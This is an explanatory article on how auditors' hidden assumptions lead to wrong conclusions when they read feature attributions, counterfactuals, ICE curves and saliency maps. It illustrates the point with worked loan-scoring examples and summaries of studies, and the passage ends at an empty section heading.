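# How users' mistaken assumptions cause errors when they audit machine-learning models through explanations

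## What does it mean to audit a model through explanations, and where do the auditor's assumptions come in?

To audit a machine-learning model is to examine it and decide whether it has some property. A regulator may need to know whether a bank's lending model relies on applicants' ages, or a hospital whether a tumour detector fails on images from one make of scanner. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to cover checking an AI company's safety and security claims as a whole.

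Auditors can rarely answer their questions by inspecting a model directly, since a neural network is a very long list of numbers. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) have therefore built methods that produce explanations, which are outputs meant to tell a person why or how a model behaves as it does. An explanation might be a bar chart of the features that raised or lowered a loan applicant's score, or a heat map over an X-ray. Auditors use these outputs as evidence, but like most evidence, they prove something only when combined with the auditor's assumptions. If those assumptions are false, an auditor can reach a confident but wrong verdict from an explanation that contains no error.

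### Why auditors look beyond test scores

Developers usually test a model by holding back some labelled cases, running the model on them and counting how often it is right. This check is weak because the held-back cases usually come from the same source as the training cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that test sets often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, meaning associations that hold in the collected data but have no causal link to the answer. One well-known image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. A model like that scores well when the test photographs include the tag, but does worse on photographs without it.

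A medical case shows how an explanation can help. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained neural networks like those in several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from journal figures and websites and the negative ones from a single American hospital, so the models could use any visible difference between the two sources to predict the diagnosis. They did well on held-back images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Heat maps of the regions that contributed most to the predictions often highlighted the laterality markers (the small marks that distinguish a patient's left from right), whose style differed between the sources. When the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved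 with the marker, and changed more than when the team swapped random patches of the same size.

Testing at an outside hospital would have revealed the drop in performance without any heat map, though not its cause. It could also have missed part of the problem, because DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as patient positioning, held in both of their datasets, so even the outside score partly reflected shortcuts. Similarly, Casper and colleagues note that a system can pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on just the cases they cover.

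Not every audit needs to look inside the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulated audits in which small neural networks acted as the auditor. For estimating how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups, more queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internals. Access was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. No human read an explanation in these simulations, so they are evidence about what auditors should ask for, but not about how well people use it. They suggest that auditors should collect more outputs when the question is about a statistic of those outputs, and use explanations when the question is what the outputs depend on.

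### The kinds of explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) built a model that uses six features to score applicants for a higher credit-card limit. The model gave a sample applicant, Alex, a score of 31, and the researchers showed people several explanations of that score. Most of the definitions here use the same situation, with invented numbers.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. Alex's chart might show −9 for his on-time payment rate and +3 for his number of loans. Two common methods are SHAP, which adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single case. In many methods, the numbers add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction, such as the average score.

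A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, Alex would have scored 50 if he had paid 95% of his bills on time instead of 80% and had one fewer loan.

An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve plots the prediction for one case as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. Alex's curve for on-time payments might climb steeply up to 90% and then flatten. The textbook chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)* contrasts ICE curves with the partial dependence plot, which averages them over many cases.

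A saliency map is a heat map over an image or text that marks the parts said to matter to the prediction, like the maps that highlighted the laterality markers.

Written reasoning is an explanation in sentences, usually produced by the same language model that gave the answer. If asked why it would refuse Alex, the model might write that his payment record is weak. That sentence is another model output, and it may not describe the computation behind the refusal.

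In their usual form, all of these are local, meaning that they explain one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by ranking features by their average importance over all applicants. Audit questions are mostly global. An auditor cares more about whether the model uses age than about whether age lowered Alex's score. So auditors usually have to reach a verdict on the whole model, even though much of their evidence concerns single predictions.

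### From an explanation to a conclusion

What fills the gap is a set of auxiliary assumptions: claims about the method, the model, the data or the provider that a reader must add to the explanation before any conclusion follows. Written out, the inference has the form

explanation + auxiliary assumptions → conclusion about the model.

Sometimes the inference is guaranteed to be correct. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) analyses an auditor who cannot see the model but can send cases to its owner, who returns the model's decision on each case with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether changing one feature, such as age, ever changes the decision. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of cases that differ only in age. This takes on the order of (1/ε)·log(1/δ) pairs, where ε is the share of pairs in which age changes the decision and δ is the chance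 the auditor will accept of missing all such pairs. If age matters in one pair in a thousand and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing it, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs.

Now suppose the model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and approves everyone whose total is above a threshold. Suppose also that the owner supplies counterfactuals. One query is then enough to tell whether the model uses age. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, and the shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. If the counterfactual leaves age unchanged, age has a weight of zero and the model ignores it for every possible applicant.

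The saving is enormous, but it depends on assumptions. The auditor knows that the model is linear, has agreed with the owner on how to compute the counterfactual, and trusts the owner to answer truthfully. If the model is not linear, its decision boundary may bend, so age can stay unchanged in this applicant's counterfactual and still decide the next applicant's case. The explanation would look the same, but it would no longer prove anything about the model as a whole.

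Most real audits have weaker support than this. They rely on four kinds of assumptions, and a conclusion drawn from a single chart can depend on all four. For example, an auditor might see a SHAP chart for one applicant in which the bar for age has zero length, and conclude that the lending model does not discriminate by age.

Assumptions about the method concern what its numbers mean. The auditor has taken a bar of zero to mean that the model does not use the feature. But attributions measure a feature against some reference, and for a linear model SHAP (in its basic form) multiplies the feature's weight by the applicant's distance from the average. Suppose the model takes off two points for every year of age. If the average age in the pool is 45, a 45-year-old applicant gets a contribution of zero. If the average is 30, the same applicant gets −30. Both charts are correct, and the model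 uses age in both cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of 105 works that no feature-attribution method is free of assumptions; the reference is one of several choices that every user inherits, usually without seeing it. The problem also affects simple models. *Do not explain without context* (2021) reports that explanations of a logistic regression with two variables differed significantly depending on the reference data.

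Assumptions about the model concern how far its behaviour in one case carries over to others. The auditor has assumed that the model treats other applicants much as it treats this one. If the model penalises age only above 60, the chart for a 45-year-old would show no sign of the penalty. The assumption is easy to make, and all nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed made it when they took the trends in Alex's ICE curves to hold for other applicants.

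Auditors also make assumptions about the data or the world, which link what matters to the model with what matters in reality. Even if the model doesn't use age, it may use the length of an applicant's credit history, which rises with age. Yadav and colleagues give the example of a home zip code that stands in for race. An auditor may also wrongly assume that a feature marked as important must carry information about the answer. Using a feature that carries none can still improve a model's predictions. If a watermark lies across the animal in a photograph, a model that detects the watermark can correct for it and identify the animal more accurately. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

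Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this supposition directly in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it helped to predict the answer. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third it did not appear at all. Networks trained on the first version did learn to use the watermark. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guesswork, they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative. The heat maps hardly reflected this difference in training, as all five attribution methods put extra importance on the watermark for all three groups of networks, including those trained without it. Whether the test picture contained a watermark explained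 more than 45% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative during training explained at most 3%.

The result comes from a narrow setting (one type of network, default settings, and importance scores without their signs). It undermines an assumption about the method as much as one about the world, because the maps tracked visible edges more closely than anything the networks had learned. This changes how one should read the COVID-19 study, since a heat map that highlights a crisp letter on a grey X-ray might have done so for any model and is weak evidence on its own. DeGrave and colleagues had stronger evidence because they also swapped the markers.

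Mistaken assumptions about the provider can invalidate an audit even if the auditor's other assumptions hold. An auditor without a copy of the model has to trust that the explanation comes from the model in use and that nobody designed it to mislead. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) concludes that an audit based only on individual decisions and their explanations is often impossible, so outsiders without access to the model cannot guarantee that it is trustworthy. For AI audits more broadly, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard assurance levels, which make clear what a reader has to assume to trust an audit's conclusions.

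### Unfaithful, over-read and over-relied upon

People who complain that explanations mislead may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different repair.

An explanation is unfaithful when it misreports what the model does. If a software bug had set the age bar to zero, the chart would be unfaithful. Over-reading means drawing a conclusion from a faithful explanation that falls outside its scope, which is the set of questions it can be used to answer correctly given how it was made. This is the error in the example of the applicant of average age. Both errors leave the reader with the same false belief about the model, but better software would fix only the unfaithful explanation. Saliency maps invite a subtler kind of over-reading. In work on detecting glaucoma from photographs of the eye, *Mask of Truth* warns that a model may focus on the correct region without using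 the correct feature there. An auditor who sees the correct region highlighted can't conclude from the map alone that the model detects the disease as a doctor would.

Over-reliance means following a model's wrong advice when one should have questioned it. A loan officer might accept a wrong score, for example, because a chart came with it. This can happen even when the chart is faithful to the model and she hasn't misread it, since she may not have looked at it closely. People can also over-rely on a model that gives no explanations.

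The distinction matters when we use experiments to learn about audits. Many studies of explanations measure whether people make better decisions with them, or trust the model to the right degree. Xuan and colleagues observe that such measures do not directly establish whether people understood the explanation. The measures also concern people who take the model's advice about a case like Alex's, whereas an auditor decides whether the bank should use the model. An auditor can get that decision wrong without ever having relied on the model's predictions.

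### Whose failure is it?

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, reviewed the scattered literature on these problems and sorted the failures into system-specific ones, which come from the model or the explanation method, and user-specific ones, which come from the inferences people make. On their account, an explanation succeeds if the model predicts accurately, the explanation method represents the model faithfully and addresses the user's needs, and the user understands the result and can use it.

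| Side | Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System | Misleading | The prediction is wrong, or the explanation is unfaithful |
| System | Competing | Parts of one explanation conflict with each other |
| System | Unstable | One method gives different explanations for similar cases |
| System | Incompatible | Different methods, such as LIME and SHAP, disagree about one prediction |
| User | Mismatched | The format does not suit the need: doctors wanted alternative hypotheses and got feature attributions |
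| User | Counterintuitive | The content contradicts what an expert already knows |
| User | Biased inference | A cognitive bias distorts the reading, as when first impressions settle the matter |

The scheme is meant for everyday users of a model and fits audits imperfectly. For example, it counts an explanation of a wrong prediction as a failure, even though a faithful one is just what an auditor hopes to find. It also treats methods that consist of a fixed formula, such as those based on gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each input), as faithful by design, because they compute what their designers defined. By that standard, the watermark maps could be faithful, and anyone who drew a false conclusion from them read too much into them. By the stricter standard that an explanation should correctly report what the model relies on, the maps themselves were at fault. Which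 description is right depends on what the maps are supposed to show, and heat maps rarely come with that information.

The table has no row for mistaken assumptions. The "mismatched" row is about format, despite its name. "Biased inference" comes closer, but an auditor who takes a zero bar to mean an unused feature is reasoning correctly from a false premise, which need not involve bias. Bove and colleagues address such cases in their discussion, where they argue that some failures occur because components that are each sound on their own don't fit together. Their example is instability. The model's behaviour may change abruptly from one case to the next, the explanation method may be designed on the assumption that it changes smoothly, and the user may have a different idea again of which cases count as similar. They add that users, and even developers, seldom know the assumptions built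 into explanation methods.

Errors can arise from a mismatch between the assumptions behind an explanation and the auditor's own assumptions. Xuan and colleagues call explanations that cause this mismatch "leaky" because they hide details of their construction that a reader needs to interpret them correctly. The resulting error is hard to catch by examining either the explanation or the auditor's reasoning alone. The age chart correctly describes the model, and the auditor's conclusion follows from the premises. The mistake is in a premise that the chart doesn't show and that the auditor may never have put into words.

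## What does each kind of explanation entitle its reader to conclude?

The conclusions a reader may draw from an explanation depend on how it was computed. Suppose a bank uses a model that scores loan applicants on two features, income and credit utilisation (the share of their available credit that they are using). Low income earns 0 points and high income earns 60. Utilisation earns 10 points at 0%, 40 points at 20% and 0 points at 80%. A model might learn to score 20% utilisation higher than 0% if people who never borrow have little credit history. The bank approves anyone whose total score is at least 40.

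To keep the sums simple, we assume that these are the only possible values, that each value of a feature is equally common, and that the two features are independent, so knowing someone's income tells you nothing about their utilisation. The average score is then 46.7. Here are three of the applicants, with the attributions SHAP would give them.

| Applicant | Utilisation | Income | Score | Decision | SHAP, utilisation | SHAP, income |
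|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | low | 0 | refused | −16.7 | −30 |
| Ben | 0% | low | 10 | refused | −6.7 | −30 |
| Carla | 80% | high | 60 | approved | −16.7 | +30 |

### SHAP compares an applicant with the average

The numbers in a SHAP chart are Shapley values. The features play the part of the game's players, and the prediction is the payout that they share. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, write v(S) for the payoff that a set of features S earns together. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output when we know the applicant's values for the features in S and nothing else. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

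φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is how far the expected score moves when we learn feature i after learning the features in S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average movement over all the orders in which one could learn the features.

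Before we know anything about Dana, we expect her score to be 46.7. When we learn that her utilisation is 80%, the expected score drops to 30, since she gets no points for utilisation and applicants average 30 points for income. When we learn that her income is low, it drops to 0. So utilisation gets −16.7 and income gets −30. Learning the features in the other order gives the same numbers, because the model simply adds the points and the features are independent.

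These values explain why Dana scored 0 rather than the average prediction of 46.7. That may be an odd comparison to make, because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, there may be no case that gets the average prediction, and in this model nobody can score 46.7.

Dana cannot work out from the values what to change. Both she and Ben have a negative bar for utilisation, but she would gain 40 points by cutting hers to 20%, while he would gain 30 by raising his to 20%. The minus sign means only that an applicant earns fewer utilisation points than average. A positive sign doesn't show which direction to change a feature either. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. A person with x = 1 gets an attribution of +2 and might think that raising x would raise the score. But the function peaks at 1, so any change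 would lower it.

A reader can work out the direction of a feature's effect by comparing attributions across applicants. Utilisation gets −6.7 at 0%, +23.3 at 20% and −16.7 at 80%. These are the model's points for utilisation minus their average, so they show the same rise and fall. The comparison works because the model adds up its points, but it describes only the score, not the decision. Carla and Dana both get −16.7, yet Carla would get the loan whatever her utilisation, since she would score 70, 100 or 60.

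Defenders of Shapley values can point out that they are the only way to divide the total that satisfies three axioms: players who always contribute equally get equal shares, players who never contribute get nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. Kumar and colleagues reply that the axiom about adding games has no obvious meaning for a model whose features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. A case with the values 10 and 0.1 gets a prediction of 1, and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. Any other pair of values whose product is 1 gets the same attributions, so the attributions don't show which feature was unusual.

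### What stands in for the missing features

To compute v(S), SHAP has to fill in values for the features it treats as unknown. Conditional SHAP takes these values from people who match the applicant on the known features, while interventional SHAP draws them from a reference population regardless of the known features. Both versions produce the same chart for Dana because her two features are independent, which is rare for real features.

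Suppose the bank's files also contain a postcode that tracks income perfectly, but the model ignores it. The interventional version gives Dana −30 for income and 0 for postcode. The conditional version gives −15 for each, since each can be inferred from the other. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses the postcode needs the interventional numbers. The conditional numbers are more useful for noticing that the postcode carries the same information as something the model does use. An auditor might discover a proxy for race this way.

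The conditional numbers also depend on which features the auditor includes. Income's number was −30 until the auditor added postcode. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and a harmless-looking one that match perfectly. They note that two fairness audits of effectively the same function could produce different numbers, depending on whether they include both features.

Each version has a drawback. The conditional one requires an extra model of how the features relate to each other, and mistakes in that model end up in the attributions. The interventional one creates combinations of features that no real person could have. If a lender's model uses debt, income and the ratio of debt to income, the method will pair one person's debt and income with somebody else's ratio. The training data contains no such applicant, so the model's output may be arbitrary, but it still goes into the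 chart. KernelSHAP, a version that works for any model, has a conditional definition, but its algorithm draws the missing features as though they were independent of the known ones. Someone who reads only the definition would expect different numbers from those that the software produces.

### LIME fits a straight line nearby

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant, asks the model to score each one, and gives the copies weights that shrink with their distance from the original. It then fits a simple linear model g to the scores by choosing coefficients that make

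Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where f is the bank's model, z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. Usually it also limits the number of features that g may use. The explanation consists of the coefficients of g.

A LIME coefficient is therefore a slope, whereas a Shapley value is an amount. A slope has a direction, which Ben needs, but that direction depends on how quickly the weights shrink. If nearly all the weight falls on copies with utilisation of 0% or 20%, the line rises by 1.5 points for each percentage point of utilisation, and Ben would rightly conclude that using some of his credit would help. If all three values get equal weight, the line falls by 0.25 points. Both lines are correct fits, but the second is a poor guide for Ben because a straight line can't follow a hump, and he can't detect this from the coefficient alone.

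Even when LIME fits the model well near an applicant's case, its coefficients may not describe changes that are realistic for that applicant. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) observe that a coefficient describes a one-unit change in one feature while the others stay fixed. This is the correct way to read any linear model, but such a change is unrealistic when features move together. They worry that users may read more into these coefficients than into the same numbers from an ordinary regression, because the coefficients come from LIME.

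### Counterfactuals depend on a measure of distance

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines an ideal counterfactual as one that alters the input as little as possible while still changing the outcome. In Dana's case, the method searches for the applicant x′ closest to her among all those who score at least 40. She could cut her utilisation to 20%, which gives her a score of 40, or move to a high income, which gives her 60. The choice between them depends on which change is smaller.

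Percentage points of utilisation and dollars of income have no common unit, so somebody has to choose a scale for comparing them. If we divide each change by the feature's range, the cut in utilisation has a length of 0.75 and the rise in income has a length of 1. The counterfactual is then the cut in utilisation, even though income has almost twice the attribution. A more usual choice is to divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of a value from the median. On that scale, the cut in utilisation has a length of 3 and the rise in income has a length of 2, so the counterfactual is now the rise in income, even though the bank's model is the same.

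*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes the same problem with two lenders. An extra year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of annual income based on one lender's data and $10,000 based on a competitor's. The two lenders may give the same applicant different explanations for this reason alone.

Dana can safely conclude only that this model would approve her if her utilisation were 20% and everything else stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues list several ways in which people conclude more than this.

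- They assume that one feature can move alone. An applicant who raises his income by changing jobs also resets his length of employment, and the lender may refuse him again for that.
- They assume that going further in the same direction is at least as good. If Dana pays off her card completely, her utilisation falls to 0%, she scores 10 and the bank still refuses her.
- They assume that the model will stay the same while they act on the advice. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so some scholars want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise.
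- They assume that there is only one kind of approval, when the change that earns a high-interest loan may be quite different from the one that earns a low-interest loan.

A search for the easiest change to an input tends to pass over features that nobody can change, and some methods exclude them from the start. Barocas and colleagues warn that counterfactuals might therefore conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic like race. In the linear case that Yadav and colleagues analysed, a feature missing from the nearest counterfactual had no weight in the model. But unless an auditor knows that the model is linear and that the search was allowed to change race, the absence of race from even a thousand counterfactuals proves very little about whether the model used it.

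US credit law has long required a different sort of explanation, in which lenders give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary on the rules suggests two ways to find these reasons. One is to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Dana is 30 points below average on income and 16.7 on utilisation, so this method gives income as the main reason. The other is to compare her with applicants who only just passed. In this model, those are the low-income people with 20% utilisation, who scored exactly 40. Dana is 40 points behind them on utilisation and level with them on income, so utilisation is her only reason. The commentary accepts both methods, even though they give Dana different reasons for the same refusal.

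### An ICE curve belongs to one applicant

An ICE curve needs no baseline and no measure of distance. Dana's curve for utilisation runs through scores of 10, 40 and 0, so she can read both the direction and the size of the change, information the Shapley value did not give her. Like interventional SHAP, though, the method may evaluate the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has.

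Dana's curve does not show how the model treats other people. Applying it to Carla would do no harm in the bank's model, because her curve has the same shape and sits 60 points higher. But suppose the bank adopts a different model, in which utilisation counts only for people with low incomes and everyone with a high income scores 60. Dana's curve stays the same, while Carla's is now flat. Dana cannot tell from her curve which model the bank is using. All nine people whom Xuan and colleagues interviewed took Alex's trends to hold for others, so they were in effect assuming an additive model like the bank's first one.

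Averaging the curves doesn't solve the problem. The partial dependence plot for the new model runs through 35, 50 and 30. It suggests that utilisation has a moderate effect on everyone, but the effect is twice as large for half the applicants and absent for the other half.

With the new model, SHAP gives Carla −4.2 for utilisation, although no change in her utilisation could alter her score. This happens because Shapley values average over the order in which we learn her features. If we learn her utilisation before her income, she might still have a low income as far as we know, and 80% utilisation lowers the scores of people with low incomes, so her expected score falls by 8.3 points. If we learn her income first, her utilisation makes no difference. The average of −8.3 and 0 is −4.2. A bar can therefore be well away from zero even when the feature makes no difference to the person concerned.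 This is the reverse of the example of the applicant of average age, in which a bar of zero hid a feature that the model used.

### Averaging local attributions

The usual way to get from single cases to the whole model is to average. The SHAP software averages the size of each feature's attribution, ignoring its sign, over all the training cases and ranks the features by the result. For the bank's new model, this gives 21.7 for income and 7.8 for utilisation. Among low-income applicants, loan approval depends only on utilisation, even though an auditor would naturally conclude from these averages that income matters nearly three times as much.

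Averaging attributions hides effects on small groups most. Suppose a model subtracts 30 points from the score of each applicant in a minority that makes up 1% of applicants, and otherwise ignores membership. Each member has an attribution of −29.7 and everyone else has +0.3, so the mean absolute attribution is only about 0.6. On a chart next to income, the bar for membership would be almost invisible, even though a discrimination audit is meant to find this kind of effect.

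Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, found the same kind of distortion in real data. They trained a model on US census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean size (0.73, compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours), but they were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean size but second by range (the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attribution), because of a few extreme cases. In the minority-penalty example, the range would be the full 30 points, so an auditor who ranked features by range would have a much better chance of spotting the penalty. An auditor who counted how often each feature made the top three could miss it entirely.

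Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten machine-learning developers, all of whom used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work, though some knew it was a problem. Seven came back to examine a model with the usual ranking and then with three alternatives. They became less sure of what the model had learned, which the researchers regarded as an improvement. Five talked about using disagreements between the rankings as leads. One developer, working with health records, looked into diastolic blood pressure after seeing one of the new rankings and found patients with readings below 20, which were almost certainly errors or missing values. Several worried that they wouldn't have time for this in their jobs. Seven volunteers are too few to show how common any of these reactions is, but however users react, the order of the features depends on how one summarises the scores. This complicates the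 advice of Salih and colleagues, who tell users of SHAP to focus on the order rather than the scores.

### From the model to the world

Everything so far concerns the model. People also use explanations to learn about the world the model describes, which requires much stronger assumptions.

Ben's ICE curve correctly shows that he would score higher if he used 20% of his credit, but this doesn't mean that borrowing more would make him more likely to repay. The model has learned that people with 20% utilisation tend to repay, perhaps because they manage money carefully, and using his card won't make Ben one of them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* states that its counterfactuals describe only what a system believes, and that one can produce them without knowing how the world works. A reader who wants to know about causes still needs an experiment, or a study designed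 to separate causes from associations.

This mistake is common among researchers. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Human coders and a language model classified 42.5% of the papers as treating the explanations as evidence about the data, not just the model. Some, for example, used SHAP values to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The rate was 16.1% for the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies a rate of a little over half for the rest.

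Wang and colleagues tested whether a good model resembles reality closely enough for its explanations to describe reality too. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, so that they knew the true process behind the outcomes. The datasets varied in the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and how many curved and interacting effects there were. For each dataset, they explained the most accurate model they could find. To test direction, they changed a feature's value and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome. To test strength, they compared the explanation method's ranking of features for the model with its ranking for the true process.

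On average the explanations did well, and SHAP did better than LIME. But in the worst cases, LIME's agreement on direction fell to about 0.5 for some datasets, which is no better than chance. SHAP's rank correlation on strength also fell to about 0.5, which means the order was loosely right but some features were badly out of place. A researcher with real data doesn't know the true process, so they can't easily tell a good case from a bad one.

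If anything, this test favored the explanations. It inferred direction from how an attribution changes as the feature changes, which is the sound way to use SHAP for this purpose. One of the typical claims that Wang and colleagues collected instead interprets positive values as helping the outcome and negative values as suppressing it. The example of Dana and Ben shows that this interpretation can be wrong even when the model is perfect. The test for strength also used the method's own explanation of the true process as the correct answer, so it could not detect any fault in how the method defines importance.

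The main cause was that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Wang and colleagues compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points of each other. In one dataset, a feature ranked first in one model and eleventh out of twenty in another. Correlated features make this worse, because a model can use one of them in place of another. Salih and colleagues saw this in medical data from 1,500 people, on which they trained four kinds of model to recognise who had had a heart attack. The models had similar accuracy, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in one and last in two others. For one patient, LIME counted alcohol consumption towards a heart attack in two of the models and against it in the other two.

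Disagreement between models is a useful warning that a feature ranking may be wrong. In the simulations, the more the ten models agreed on the ranking, the closer it was to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement was much more weakly correlated with getting the direction of the features' effects right (0.33 and 0.22). Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them.

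An explanation may accurately describe the model a bank has deployed even though nine other models would have used other features, and that disagreement makes no difference to an audit of the deployed model. The disagreement matters when the auditor goes on to argue that the model is right to rely on a feature because the feature really predicts repayment, or that a feature with a short bar in the explanation must also be unimportant to repayment in reality.

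### Importance without information

A feature can merit its importance score even if it is unrelated to the quantity the model is meant to predict. Suppose a bank estimates applicants' salaries from the money that arrives in their accounts, which is a mix of salary and transfers from their own savings. The size of the transfers is unrelated to salary, so the best model subtracts them from the total. If someone's transfers are $500 above average, interventional SHAP assigns transfers −$500, which is correct because the model did subtract them. But a reader would be wrong to conclude that people with large transfers earn less. Transfers are a suppressor here, as a watermark would be if a network used it to clean up a photograph.

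Clark and colleagues warn that someone who sees a model using such a feature may want to remove it, which could make the model worse. In their experiment, networks trained with an uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 whether the watermark in the test photographs was informative, uninformative or absent. These networks had not learned a shortcut and needed no fix, but a heat map can't distinguish this case from the harmful one.

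In the 2026 experiments, Clark and colleagues also asked what makes an area light up, if not information about the answer, and set out what several hypotheses would predict. If heat maps reflect information, the area should get the most importance in networks for which the watermark had been a clue, even in photographs without a watermark, since its absence is also a clue that the animal is a cat. If they reflect suppression, networks that had seen an uninformative watermark should give the area more importance than those that had never seen one. If they reflect novelty, networks that had never seen a watermark should give the area the most importance. If they mainly reflect how much something stands out in the picture, the training should hardly matter.

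To separate these, the team showed every network the same test photographs with and without the watermark. Whatever the networks had trained on, the watermark's area received about twice the image's average importance per pixel when the watermark was present, and about the average when it was absent. A simple edge-detecting filter, which doesn't use a network at all, produced much the same pattern. Novelty played some part, since the networks trained without any watermarks gave the watermark the most importance.

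The team then reversed how the computer stored brightness, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright ones low numbers. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. Yet under three of the five methods, the area with the bright watermark now generally received less importance than the same area without it. The likely reason is the baseline, a reference value that is usually zero. Integrated gradients, one of the three methods, multiplies a pixel's distance from the baseline by the network's sensitivity to that pixel. A pixel stored as a number near zero therefore gets little importance however much the network relies on it, just as an applicant of average age gets no bar for age.

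Another experiment dealt with whole images instead of a small area. The networks distinguished animals from vehicles, and one group was trained on pictures in which many animals were darker and many vehicles brighter. These networks learned to use the difference, scoring 0.97 when it was present and 0.64 when brightness was no longer correlated with the class. But for four of the five methods, the importance assigned to brightness mostly followed the brightness of the test picture, even in networks whose training gave them no reason to use it.

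The exception was a method called deconvolution. It gave lightness extra importance in darkened and brightened pictures only when the network had learned to use lightness as a clue, as an auditor would hope. But in the watermark experiment, the same method highlighted the watermark in every group of networks. An auditor with one model and one heat map could not have known which of the two situations she was in.

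## What must an auditor assume about a model before an explanation can prove anything?

An explanation proves a claim about a model if the claim is true of every model that could have produced that explanation. How much it proves depends on which models the auditor thought possible before seeing it. If she knows that a bank uses a simple points system, one good explanation can rule out nearly all the alternatives, but it may rule out hardly any if she knows only that the bank uses some neural network.

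In Yadav and colleagues' theory of auditing, the auditor starts with a set of candidate models, sends the owner a case, and discards every candidate that would have given a different decision or explanation. She picks each case so that even the least helpful reply rules out as many candidates as possible, and she stops once all the remaining candidates agree on the property she cares about. She can stop without knowing which of them the owner uses, so an audit never needs more queries than learning the whole model would.

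### One counterfactual, two models

Suppose applicants have two features, a and b, and the bank's model approves anyone for whom 3a + 4b is at least 25. The auditor doesn't know these numbers, but she knows that the model is linear. She asks about an applicant at (0, 0). The bank replies that the model refuses this applicant and that the nearest approved point is (3, 4), which is 5 units away.

She learns very little from the refusal alone, since it fits any weights as long as the threshold is above zero. With the counterfactual, she can draw the whole boundary. In a linear model, the nearest counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the weights on a and b must be in the ratio 3 to 4, and the boundary passes through (3, 4).

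Now suppose the bank approves only applicants within 5 units of the point (6, 8). A model might learn this rule if moderate values of both features went with repayment. The nearest approved point to (0, 0) is again (3, 4), so the auditor gets the same reply and draws the same straight line. This time the line is wrong for many applicants. An applicant at (12, 16) falls on the approved side of it, but the model refuses them.

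She could also have started with an applicant at (6, 0). The nearest approved point is then (6, 3), which leaves a unchanged, so an auditor who assumed linearity would have certified that the model ignores a. For an applicant at (6, 14), the counterfactual is (6, 13), so the advice is to reduce b.

If (3, 4) really is the nearest approved point to (0, 0), the model refuses everyone less than 5 units from (0, 0), even if its boundary isn't linear. However, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, point out that practical software searches locally until it finds some close case with a different decision, rather than solving for the nearest point. Such a counterfactual guarantees nothing about the cases in between.

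### Anchors and decision paths

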